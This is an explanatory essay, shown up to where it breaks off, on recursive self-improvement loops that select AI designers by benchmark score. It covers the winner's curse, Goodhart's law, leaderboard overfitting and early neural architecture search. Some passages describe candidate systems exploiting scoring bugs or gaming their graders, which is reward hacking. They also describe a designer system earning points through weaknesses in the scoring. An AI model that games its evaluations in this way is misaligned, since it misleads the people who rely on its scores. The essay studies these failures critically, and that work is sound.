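# AI systems that design their successors, and the limits of selecting them on a fixed benchmark

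## The proposal that high-scoring AI systems should design the next ones

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could help build a better AI system, which could then help build one better still. One version works roughly like selective breeding. Engineers build many systems, run them all on the same large set of tests, and have the highest scorers design the next batch. They then repeat the process, without anyone needing to understand why the good designs work.

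The hope is that after enough rounds the loop will produce general systems, which can do kinds of work nobody built or selected them for, but it may just produce systems that are very good at the tests. People have argued about machines that design machines since the 1960s, mostly in the abstract. Since 2016, experiments have also used this sort of selection to search for neural networks, learning rules and agent code, which makes it possible to check the argument one part at a time.

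In early 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long debated AI risk, made an unusually concrete version of the proposal. The commenter worked on the software that runs AI models. At that level all models look much alike, in that a neural network turns input into output and something evaluates the output. The commenter posted a short version of the plan under *AGI in sight* (2023), a warning by the AI company Conjecture that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area) might be less than five years away. The rule for choosing which systems design the next ones appears in the comments on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a reply to an economist.

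### How the loop runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its architecture, which is set before training, is the operations it contains and how they connect. Training, which accounts for most of the cost, gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A network with a good architecture can't do anything useful until it is trained, and one with a poor architecture may never learn much, however long the training lasts.

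The commenter's starting point was that an architecture is easy to write down. It is a graph in which each node has a type of operation and connections to other nodes. Whole modules, such as an image network, a text network and a memory, can be connected in the same way, and the commenter called that larger graph a "cognitive architecture". Either kind can be described by filling in the fields of a short file, and the completed file amounts to one long number, so any program that can output a number can propose an AI system. Most of its proposals will be terrible. Twenty nodes with ten possible operations each give 10^20 layouts, without counting the different ways to connect them, and the commenter granted that blind guessing would fail with so many possibilities.

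Put in order, the plan goes like this:

1. People put together a task suite, or benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with an automatic score. The tasks cover vision, sound, text and the control of robots. They come in too many variations to memorise, and they are hard enough that even the top 1% of people fall short of full marks.
2. People also write the file format and stock it with modules from published AI papers.
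3. A first designer fills in some files. It can be a simple reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from trial and reward. Each file describes one candidate.
4. The candidates go through training and then through the suite. Each gets a development score, the number that the search uses to decide what to keep.
5. The search keeps the *n* "most distinct" winners. Researchers call such a stock of parents a population, or an archive.
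6. The parents propose the next files. If a parent proposes a design that the search has already tried, it gets the old results back at once.
7. The new candidates go to step 4.

Two additions make this more than a search for good layouts. First, the suite eventually includes the task "fill in this file to make a better AGI", so candidates earn points for designing well. Second, when a system fails in actual use, people or software turn the failure into a new task. The commenter's example was a factory robot that runs into a piece of chewing gum. Chewing gum is then added to the factory simulator, and every later candidate has to handle it.

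Most of the plan's ambition sits in the score. The commenter wanted the bulk of the points to go to success at the first try on unfamiliar tasks. An architecture that has learned a hundred games and then does very well at game 101 should beat one that only plays the hundred. A system that passes the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, without ever having read a book about it should beat one that crammed. So should one that has handled fine wire with a robot arm, has passed an electronics exam, and then builds a working circuit in a simulator on its first attempt. There is also a penalty for complicated, specialised designs. In symbols that comes to something like

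score = a·F + b·N − c·K

where F is performance on familiar tasks, N is first-try performance on new ones, K is the complexity of the architecture, and b is large. The commenter named the ingredients and left the weights open.

The word "distinct" in step 5 matters too. If the best ten candidates are near-copies of each other, they will propose similar designs, and a much better design unlike theirs will never be tried. Keeping a few unusual candidates gives up some score now but leaves more variety to choose from later. The comments don't specify how to measure distinctness, so whoever builds the system must also decide that.

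### Older versions of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

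The first step of that argument is hard to fault, because the definition includes the ability to design AI. A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that ability, since a system can top a suite of games and exams and be no better at design than its predecessor. Even if a machine can design a better successor, each improvement might be harder to achieve than the last, so progress could continue without an intelligence explosion.

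In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which uses proof rather than guesswork to decide when to rewrite itself. The machine runs one program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. It holds a formal description of its hardware, code and environment, plus a utility function, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only once it has proved that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search without it. Continuing to search might turn up a better rewrite, so the proof must account for that possibility. Any rewrite that meets this condition is therefore the best choice available, given the machine's axioms.

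A proof about future reward needs axioms that formally model the world the machine works in, and nobody has such a model for anything like the setting of a modern language model. The machine also can't adopt a helpful rewrite unless it can prove that the rewrite helps. The LessWrong plan replaces the proof with a test score, as do more recent agents that rewrite their own code. People can run this loop in practice, but it will sometimes accept a harmful change.

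Jeff Clune, an American computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming and Uber's AI laboratory, came closest to the LessWrong plan in "AI-GAs" (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. Clune's main argument is that, in the history of machine learning, hand-made solutions have tended to lose to learned ones once there was enough computing power and data. Vision researchers spent years writing detectors for edges and textures, but networks that learned their own features outperformed those detectors. Clune expects the rest of AI to go the same way, and proposes work on three "pillars": searching for architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the learners train. Darwinian evolution serves as an existence proof, since it is a simple process with no designer and it produced general intelligence. It took far more trial and error than anyone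 could reproduce, so Clune is betting that engineers can find large shortcuts.

Environments are a less developed part of the LessWrong plan than of Clune's programme. The plan's tasks can include new real-world objects, such as the chewing gum, but people still write the grading programs. Much of the later dispute was about this reliance on human-written graders.

### What "general" could mean

Generality comes in degrees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at a honeycomb and imagine a dam in that shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, gave this example in the podcast interview recorded in *Full Transcript*. He added that humans aren't fully general either, or they would be as good at programming as they are at throwing. We can judge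 a system's generality by how wide a range of tasks it covers and how much retraining it needs for a new one.

François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, gave that question a precise form in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). Chollet separates skill from the efficiency of acquiring skill. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it. Give a system enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data and it can reach almost any level at chess while learning nothing of use elsewhere. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it started with, and the practice it gets, into skill at tasks that call for generalisation. With the weighting terms left out, each task contributes roughly

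generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where the priors are the built-in knowledge relevant to the task. Suppose two systems with negligible priors reach the same level at a new and equally difficult game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand. On that game the quick learner counts as about a hundred times as intelligent, though a leaderboard would show a tie.

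By this standard the LessWrong score is a good deal better than an ordinary benchmark average, because it measures first-try success, which is skill after almost no experience. But Chollet also points out that a task can be new to a system without being new to its developer, who may have built in the answer. A task is truly novel only if it is new to both.

In the loop, the search takes the developer's role. A candidate in round 30 may never have played game 101, but its ancestors all did, and the search selected them partly for their scores on it. Thirty rounds of selection can therefore build a good deal of knowledge about game 101 into an architecture, even though no candidate ever practised the game. A clean measurement needs held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in any choice during the search. A task stops being held out once anyone uses it to pick a winner, so a suite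 that awards most of its points for novelty needs a steady supply of new tasks. The plan only partly explains where they would come from.

### The case for the loop

The commenter considered half of the case obviously correct and easy to test. People, with a little help from language models, could write a file format that covers every deep-learning technique since 2012 and vastly more that nobody has tried. The format would presumably also cover designs for AGI that human researchers haven't found.

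The existence of better designs somewhere in the search space is a weaker argument than it sounds, since every good novel also exists somewhere in the space of character strings. The proposal depends on feedback, with better systems suggesting better designs so that the search wastes less effort as it goes. Yudkowsky describes an alarming version of this mechanism in his interview, where he says that the most obvious critical threshold for an AI is "can write the next AI", and that past it the process snowballs.

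The commenter expected the loop to stop once all the candidates reached the maximum score on the tasks, because the scores could then no longer separate a better design from a worse one. The commenter thought this would happen at a "low superintelligence", a system somewhat smarter than people, and named hardware and access to robots as further limits.

A computer scientist in the same exchange disputed the ceiling, arguing that human researchers who exhaust a benchmark write a harder one, and that a system able to do what a good machine-learning engineer does could do the same. Even if the process stopped improving after five rounds of writing a better successor, it might complete several years of human research in a short time. The commenter answered that the system would not be able to invent a better benchmark and explain why it was better. The computer scientist replied that the system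 then isn't AGI, since humans could do something concrete with a few more years of research that it never could.

The computer scientist has the better of this, I think most readers would agree, but at a cost to the plan.

 

The commenter used "designing the next AI" to mean filling in a file and waiting for a score, while the computer scientist used it to mean everything a research team does, including deciding what to measure. The larger job has no fixed ceiling, but it also lacks the fixed score that made the loop simple enough to automate.

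### Objections from the same threads

A sceptic in the discussion under Mowshowitz's *Response* doubted that the process would produce broad ability. The sceptic argued that connecting a model like GPT-4 to a chess program and training it on the results would make it very good at chess but wouldn't change its LSAT score. Doing the same with a hundred games might produce a hundred separate skills. The sceptic added that teams had been trying to make general game players through self-play for about a decade, with little success.

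The commenter replied that the earlier attempts didn't count, because only scale had turned out to matter and only three companies had ever had the money for it. The commenter also argued that breadth does appear in large systems, since GPT-4 and PaLM-E, a Google model that controls robots, could both handle some tasks without specific training. These models are fair evidence that general systems are possible, but poor evidence for this loop, because their breadth came from training on enormous amounts of data, not from selecting architectures on a suite of games. Extra points for game 101 help only if some candidates already have a little of the ability in question, since selection can't favour a trait that no candidate shows.

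The commenter's answer about deception was also inconsistent with their reliance on transfer elsewhere. They said the system shouldn't be much good at deception because no automatic benchmark for it exists. But a system that does well at game 101 is by definition good at something it never trained for. If the loop produces the intended generality, the system will also gain some abilities that the suite doesn't test, and some of those will be unwelcome.

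The sceptic also pointed to tasks without an automatic score. A program can score millions of games of Go in the time a person needs to read one novel, but no algorithm can judge whether a machine has written a better *Winds of Winter* than George R. R. Martin would. The sceptic put open mathematical problems in the same class. That example is weaker now, because software can check a formal proof line by line and AI systems have since solved problems that had been open for decades. The commenter conceded the novel but argued that software, driving, logistics, construction and manufacturing can all be graded objectively, and that a system that can do all of them can make copies of itself, regardless of how well it writes.

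*Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes a recent version of the loop that doesn't use a single score. The process, which his colleagues discussed after the AGI-26 conference, is to measure a system on a profile that includes breadth, learning, transfer, calibration and cost, then choose another cognitive mechanism from the research literature. A profile hides less than an average does, but someone still has to decide whether a system that gained in transfer and lost in calibration has improved. That may be why Goertzel wants the loop "governed" and "guided".

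The commenter raised the objection of cost unprompted. Each candidate would probably be larger than any AI model of the time and would need training before it could be scored, so a modest search of 100 candidates a round for 20 rounds would take 2,000 training runs. By the commenter's count, the three companies with enough money had together run at most ten full-scale experiments. The commenter suggested reusing trained components from one round to the next. Later researchers found other ways to save money, such as testing small models in place of large ones, or leaving the model's weights alone and changing only the harness, the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. Each of these methods adds an assumption, for instance that the layout that scores best in a small model will also score best in a large one.

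### Four conditions

The loop must meet four conditions to produce increasingly general systems, and a search can meet some of them but fail the rest.

1. The gain in score is real. Scores are noisy, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true quality, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. A candidate can also raise its score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score stands for, which is reward hacking. A game player that finds a bug in the scoring program has not become better at the game.

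2. The gain carries over to tasks outside the suite. Only held-out tasks can show this, and they are most convincing when they differ in kind from the tasks in the search. New levels of a familiar game are a much weaker test than a new game, and a new game is weaker than a job that isn't a game.

3. Higher-scoring systems are better designers. The direct check is a swap test: an earlier and a later designer start from the same system with the same budget, and researchers compare the successors they produce. Without such a check, a rising score may only mean that the search has gone on longer, or that each designer started from a better system than the last one had.

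4. Each round yields enough to sustain the next. Suppose every round adds a fixed fraction of what the previous round added. If the opening round adds 10 points of ability and the fraction is one half, all later rounds together add only another 10, and nearly all of that arrives within half a dozen rounds. If the fraction is 1 or more, the loop keeps going until something else runs out, such as money, hardware, or tasks hard enough to tell the candidates apart.

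## Why the top scorer on a benchmark is usually worse than its score

The first of the four conditions is that the gain in score is real. It can fail just because scores depend partly on luck and the selection rule keeps the highest one, even if nobody cheats, the scoring program has no bugs and every task in the suite is fair.

Write a candidate's development score as

score = true quality + error

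A candidate's true quality is the average score it would get over endless testing on tasks of the same kind. The error is the difference between one particular score and that average. It comes from the choice of tasks in the suite, the random weights that training started from, and the randomness in the model's answers. If the errors average out to zero, the score of a candidate picked before the test is right on average.

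The top scorer's result usually overstates its ability. Most winners are both good and lucky, so choosing the candidate with the highest score also tends to choose one with a large error in its favor. This effect is called the winner's curse. If ten equally good systems took the same benchmark, the winner's lead would be entirely luck, and on a fresh set of tasks it would do no better, on average, than the other nine.

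### A loop that improves nothing

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a study of how researchers test self-improving systems, work out how the winner's curse affects a loop that makes no progress. Their hypothetical loop scores a starting system and then 99 proposals, each exactly as good as the starting system. It accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far.

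The loop still accepts 4.2 of them on average. The second system it scores is exactly as good as the first, so it has a 1/2 chance of getting the higher score. The third has a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on down to the hundredth, which has a 1/100 chance of beating the other 99. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

With 1,000 proposals it is 6.5.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The loop's measured gain is therefore 2.51 standard deviations, all of it noise. For example, if every system has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 400 tasks, one standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, and the loop's best score rises from 50% to about 56%. A chart of the best score so far would show quick early gains and then a plateau, as a chart of a successful search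 also tends to do.

The false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores in total, so it is the same for one round of 100 as for ten rounds of ten.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. In a real loop they aren't, because candidates take the same tasks and many descend from the same parents. If the suite happens to be easy for all of them, their scores rise together and no candidate overtakes another. With perfectly correlated errors, the loop would accept nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat 2.51 as a reference point rather than a limit on real loops. A team can measure the false gain directly by running its own loop with shuffled feedback and seeing how much apparent progress it produces.

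### When some candidates really are better

Now let the candidates differ. Suppose their true quality follows a bell curve centred on the starting system, with standard deviation *t*, and the noise has standard deviation *s*. Independent spreads add as squares, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). Write m for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 2.51 for N = 100. The winner's score then exceeds the starting system's true quality by, on average,

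apparent gain = √(t² + s²) × m

Quality accounts for a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the variance in the scores. With bell curves, that is also the fraction of any candidate's lead that we should expect to be real. Multiplying the two gives

true gain = t² / √(t² + s²) × m

Here is what happens with t = 0.3:

| Candidates | Noise *s* | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.62 | 0.22 |
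| 1,000 | 1 | 3.38 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

A perfect test would pick the best of the 100 candidates, which is on average 0.75 better than the starting point. The candidate picked by the noisy test is on average less than 0.25 better, but its score shows an improvement of more than 2.25.

The second and third rows require about the same amount of testing. Cutting the noise from 1 to 0.3 takes about 11 independent tests of each candidate, or roughly 1,100 tests in all, while testing ten times as many candidates once each takes 1,000. Compared with testing more candidates, repeating the tests nearly doubles the true gain but cuts the apparent gain by two thirds. A team that publishes only its development score would therefore look better if it chose the worse method.

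In a single contest, we can correct the winner's score by multiplying its lead by t²/(t² + s²), which is 8% in the first row and 50% in the third. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest kind of error to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. The correction needs decent estimates of t and s, though. It makes the reported score more accurate, but if all the candidates had equally noisy tests, it leaves their order unchanged and so doesn't find a better winner.

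In a loop, unlike in a single contest, later candidates must also beat the winner's recorded score. In the first row of the table, the winner is really 0.22 better than the start but was measured as 2.62 better. A later candidate that is really 1 better than the start, more than four times the winner's improvement, would replace it only if error raised its score by at least 1.62, which happens about one time in twenty. Retesting the current best on new tasks before each comparison removes most of this handicap.

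A more serious weakness of the formula is that it assumes a bell curve. Under that assumption, harder selection always brings some true gain, even if small. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the true goal and the measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. With some tails, selecting very hard on the measure can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is broken so that the scoring program awards it full marks. A search over ten candidates has about a 1% chance of including one, but a search over 10,000 will include about ten, and one of them will be selected.

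### A suite is a sample of tasks

Much of the error comes from the choice of tasks, and here the LessWrong commenter's insistence on a broad suite helps. Treat the suite as *n* tasks drawn independently from a much larger pool, each with a score between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has also fixed a list of K candidates before seeing any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, start from a standard bound for this case. The chance that even one of the K candidates has a suite score more than ε away from its average over the whole pool is at most 2K·exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

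gap ≤ √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n ), with probability at least 1 − δ

The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of n independent results is far from its expected value. The factor K comes from adding up that bound over all K candidates.

ASI-ARCH, a search for language-model architectures, ran 1,773 experiments. With K = 1,773 and δ = 5%, the gap can be as large as 0.59 on 16 tasks but is at most 0.075 on 1,000. A candidate that scores 80% could therefore have a true average of 21% if the benchmark has 16 tasks, but at least 72% if it has 1,000.

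The number of candidates, K, affects the gap much less than the number of tasks, n, because K sits inside a logarithm. For a single candidate the two gaps would be 0.34 and 0.043, and testing 1,773 candidates less than doubles them. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point for all 1,773 candidates, the suite would need about 56,000 tasks. These are worst-case figures, and most real gaps are smaller.

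Small samples make rankings less reliable in practice. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search engines, resampled the test queries 1,000 times to see how stable the rankings were. The leading system's rank varied much more on a private set of 45 queries than on the public set of 5,793. On the private queries, with the benchmark's usual labels, the public leader ranked fourth on average by one measure and third by another.

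The sample size also depends on what counts as a task. A suite of 16 games with 1,000 levels each has 16,000 levels, which is plenty for estimating how a candidate would do on new levels of those games, but it is still a sample of only 16 for estimating how the candidate would do on new games.

The bound applies only to the pool that the tasks came from. If the pool consists of video games, testing a candidate on a million more games would give a precise estimate of its average over video games but leave its result on a law exam as uncertain as before. A broad suite is better than a narrow one because it represents a wider pool. But even then, adding tasks from that pool doesn't establish how a candidate would do on a different one, so the second condition needs its own evidence.

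### When the search learns from its own scores

The loop is designed to violate the bound's other assumption, that the candidates are fixed in advance. As with game 101, each round of selection fits the designs a little more closely to the tasks in the suite. The designs are then no longer independent of the tasks, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to their scores on those tasks.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a contestant's benchmark score without any learning. A competition hides the answers to n yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits random guesses. About half of these submissions score above 50%. The contestant keeps only those and takes their majority vote on each question. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions, the vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount that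 grows like √(k/n). For the best of k guesses fixed in advance, the excess grows only like √(ln k / n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first excess by ten and the second by about 1.7.

In one simulation, a contestant's public score was based on 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden answers. On the other 8,000, the contestant's final entry was no more accurate than random guessing.

An honest analyst can get a similar result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 rows each of training and holdout data. Each row had 10,000 random numbers and a coin-flip label, so no method could truly beat 50%. Their analyst looked for columns that correlated with the label in the training data and, as a precaution, threw out any whose correlation didn't show up with the same sign in the holdout. The analyst then combined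 the 500 strongest columns into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout. The precaution caused the false holdout score because, once the holdout had been used to choose columns, it was no longer an independent test.

The reusable holdout is a remedy for overfitting that limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout data. The analyst submits each question to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added and counts the question toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. Thresholdout can handle a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

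In the coin-flip experiment, the method prevented the false score. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the columns a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, they ran the experiment with looser settings than their proof requires, so the results are evidence that the method works, but the proof's guarantee doesn't cover them.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, suits a leaderboard. It announces a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so contestants can't build on small lucky improvements. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for a list of candidates fixed in advance. The Ladder's error bound shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to a bit under six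 times with a randomised version. Neither version solves the problem for a very small suite. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

A self-improving loop could adopt the Ladder's margin with almost no extra work, and some newer rules for accepting changes have similar error guarantees. But a designer works better with more feedback. If it can read the full record of which tasks each parent failed and how, it can improve the next design much faster than from a single score, but it can also fit the design to those particular tasks much faster.

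### Errors that more testing won't remove

So far we have treated the score as a noisy measure of the right thing, but it may measure the wrong thing. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four kinds of failure that need different fixes.

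Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the winner's curse. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" models the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and points out that the effect occurs with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes candidates into a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. One example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. When AI systems design their successors, game scores might correlate with general problem-solving ability among ordinary candidates. After 30 rounds of selection, all the surviving candidates may solve the problems equally well, and the remaining differences in score may come from reaction time. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sharp and come with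 little warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Drilling pupils in test-taking makes their test results a poorer guide to what they know, and altering their grades makes the results useless as a guide. A designer could do the equivalent of drilling by adding a module that only handles the suite's answer format.

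Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The LessWrong plan creates such a party once it gives candidates points for designing high-scoring successors, because a designer can then earn points by exploiting any weakness in the scoring.

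More testing helps only with the first kind. Split the error into two parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose one candidate exploits a scoring bug worth 5 points, and the noise in a single test is 2.5 points. Averaging 100 independent tests reduces the noise to 0.25 points but doesn't reduce the 5-point advantage. The candidate that exploits the bug is now more likely to win, because there is less noise to offset its advantage. New tasks don't help if the same faulty program scores them, and neither does replacing the program with an AI judge that makes the same mistakes.

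### What happened on real benchmarks

For about a decade, image recognition researchers tuned their networks on the same public test images, published the winners and built the next networks on them. This process is much like the LessWrong loop with people as the designers, so by the same reasoning, image recognition should have gone badly wrong.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the results on two of the most heavily used benchmarks by making new test sets. ImageNet has photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures of ten kinds. The team followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, mostly from the same period as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students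 did the work that paid students had done for the original. The team then ran models from a decade of research on the new sets, which had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss the team equates with about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th both times. The ImageNet leader, PNASNet, came third on the new images, and NASNet moved up from fourth to first. Both came from automated architecture search, and neither lost more accuracy than the hand-designed networks did.

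To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues divided it into three parts: the effect of reusing the old test images, any difference between the two pools of images, and luck in the new sample. Luck can't explain much, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. If reuse had inflated the scores, each point gained on the old test would bring less than a point on the new one, because newer models benefited from more years of tuning on the old images.

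The team found the opposite. For CIFAR-10 the relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so that a model with 95% on the old test gets about 88% on the new one, and a model with 90% gets about 79%. Five points of progress on the old images became more than eight on the new. On ImageNet, one point became about 1.1.

The remaining possible explanation is the pool of images. Crowd workers had judged whether each photograph showed a given object, and the team could make a test set harder or easier by changing how many workers had to agree. It built three sets from the same Flickr photographs, all with correct labels. On average, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test when the set best matched the original for agreement, and 2.1 points higher when it used the photographs with the most agreement. This detail of how people picked the images moved the scores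 by about 14 points, which is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks (the standard kind for images) in the test, leaving out AlexNet and a few others at its level. In a smaller check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images, so the new ones seem to be harder only for the models.

This supports using the benchmark to select models, but not taking their scores at face value. However, the experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope intact.

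Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of differing pools by using data from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score throughout the competition, but the private score decides the final ranking. A gap between the two scores is therefore a fairly clean sign of overfitting to the public part. The team examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

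Of the competitions, 34 were scored on plain accuracy, and in all but one of these the public and private scores were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by at most about one point in the four most popular competitions, one of which had received 35,000 submissions. The team also calculated how large a gap chance alone would produce. Many gaps were larger than that, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to matter much.

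Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, for mundane reasons. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and two others had private sets of 100 and 209. In the fourth, the split wasn't random. The fifth had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people, so the sample was effectively much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

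### Why practice went better than theory

Reuse may have done so little harm for at least two reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, since they mostly use the test set to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Recht and colleagues add that the models people try are rather alike. They come from similar training methods on the same data and often make the same mistakes, so there are far fewer different candidates than the number of submissions suggests. The ImageNet experiment offers little evidence for favoring either explanation over the other.

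The shrinkage formula also explains why the models' order was stable. The margin of error around a leading ImageNet score was about 0.35 points, while the scores of the convolutional networks above AlexNet's level spanned about 14 points. The true spread was much larger than the noise, so nearly all of a model's lead over the average model was real. The order did change between models with close scores, such as PNASNet and NASNet, which had been 0.4 points apart.

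A loop in which AI systems design their successors spends much of its time comparing closely related systems that differ very little. The leading entries in a mature competition also tend to be close. For a Kaggle contest on photo quality, Blum and Hardt tested whether the top submission on the public leaderboard was significantly better than each of the next nine. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference for only two of them.

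Automatic tuning can also inflate the leader's score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. It said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score, and its results show a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. The LessWrong loop does this kind of tuning fully automatically. *MLE-bench* (2024), which grades AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards because submissions had sometimes overfitted the public ones.

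Moritz Hardt, who co-authored the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, contributed to both the warnings and the reassuring evidence. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he concludes that benchmarks are good for ranking models but poor for measuring them. The most striking support is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise made as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. This is encouraging for a search over image architectures, since it suggests that the winners aren't just good at one set of photographs.

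Hardt doesn't expect the same stability from language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training images, but language models learn from huge collections of web text, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of that text resembled the test. The weaker of two models may have had training data that prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. This is practical for one comparison, but in a search it adds to the compute needed for every candidate.

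Combining many tasks into one ranking gives broad suites another weakness. Hardt compares it to an election and argues that greater diversity among the tasks makes the result more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as the presence of weak models. Suppose system A beats system B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the suite ranks systems by their average place, so A wins. If two weak systems are added that lose to both on the first two tasks but beat A, but not B, on the third, A's places become first, first and fourth. B's are still second, second and first, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this reversal, but it gives the most weight to whichever task has the widest spread of scores. A loop that ranks by average place gets a new set of weak candidates every round, and they could decide which of two good parents designs the next generation.

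## Neural architecture search on image benchmarks, 2016 to 2020

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a program to design the layout of a neural network. Between 2016 and 2020 it was the first large trial of automated design, mostly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two image benchmarks that Recht and colleagues rechecked. The networks were tiny by 2026 standards, but the procedure closely matches the opening steps of the LessWrong plan. By the end of the period, the experiments needed little enough computing that other researchers could repeat them without the sophisticated search strategy.

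A survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), *Neural Architecture Search*, traces architecture search back to at least the late 1980s and splits it into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program may propose. The search strategy picks which to try next. The performance estimate measures how good a candidate is, either by training it fully or by a method that uses less compute. People set up all three, and the search space may matter most. A large space of basic operations might contain something new, but it takes much longer to search than a small space of proven components, which is unlikely to contain anything new.

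### A network that writes networks

The paper that made the field popular came from two researchers at Google. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. The controller was an LSTM, then the standard kind of recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and takes each output as its next input. For CIFAR-10 the search went like this:

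1. The controller chooses the height of the first layer's filters, the small pattern detectors that a network slides across an image. The options are 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. It then chooses their width and their number, and moves on to the next layer, where it also picks which earlier layers to connect.
2. A computer builds the network and trains it on 45,000 images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
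3. The trained network labels 5,000 other images. The best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed, is the controller's reward.
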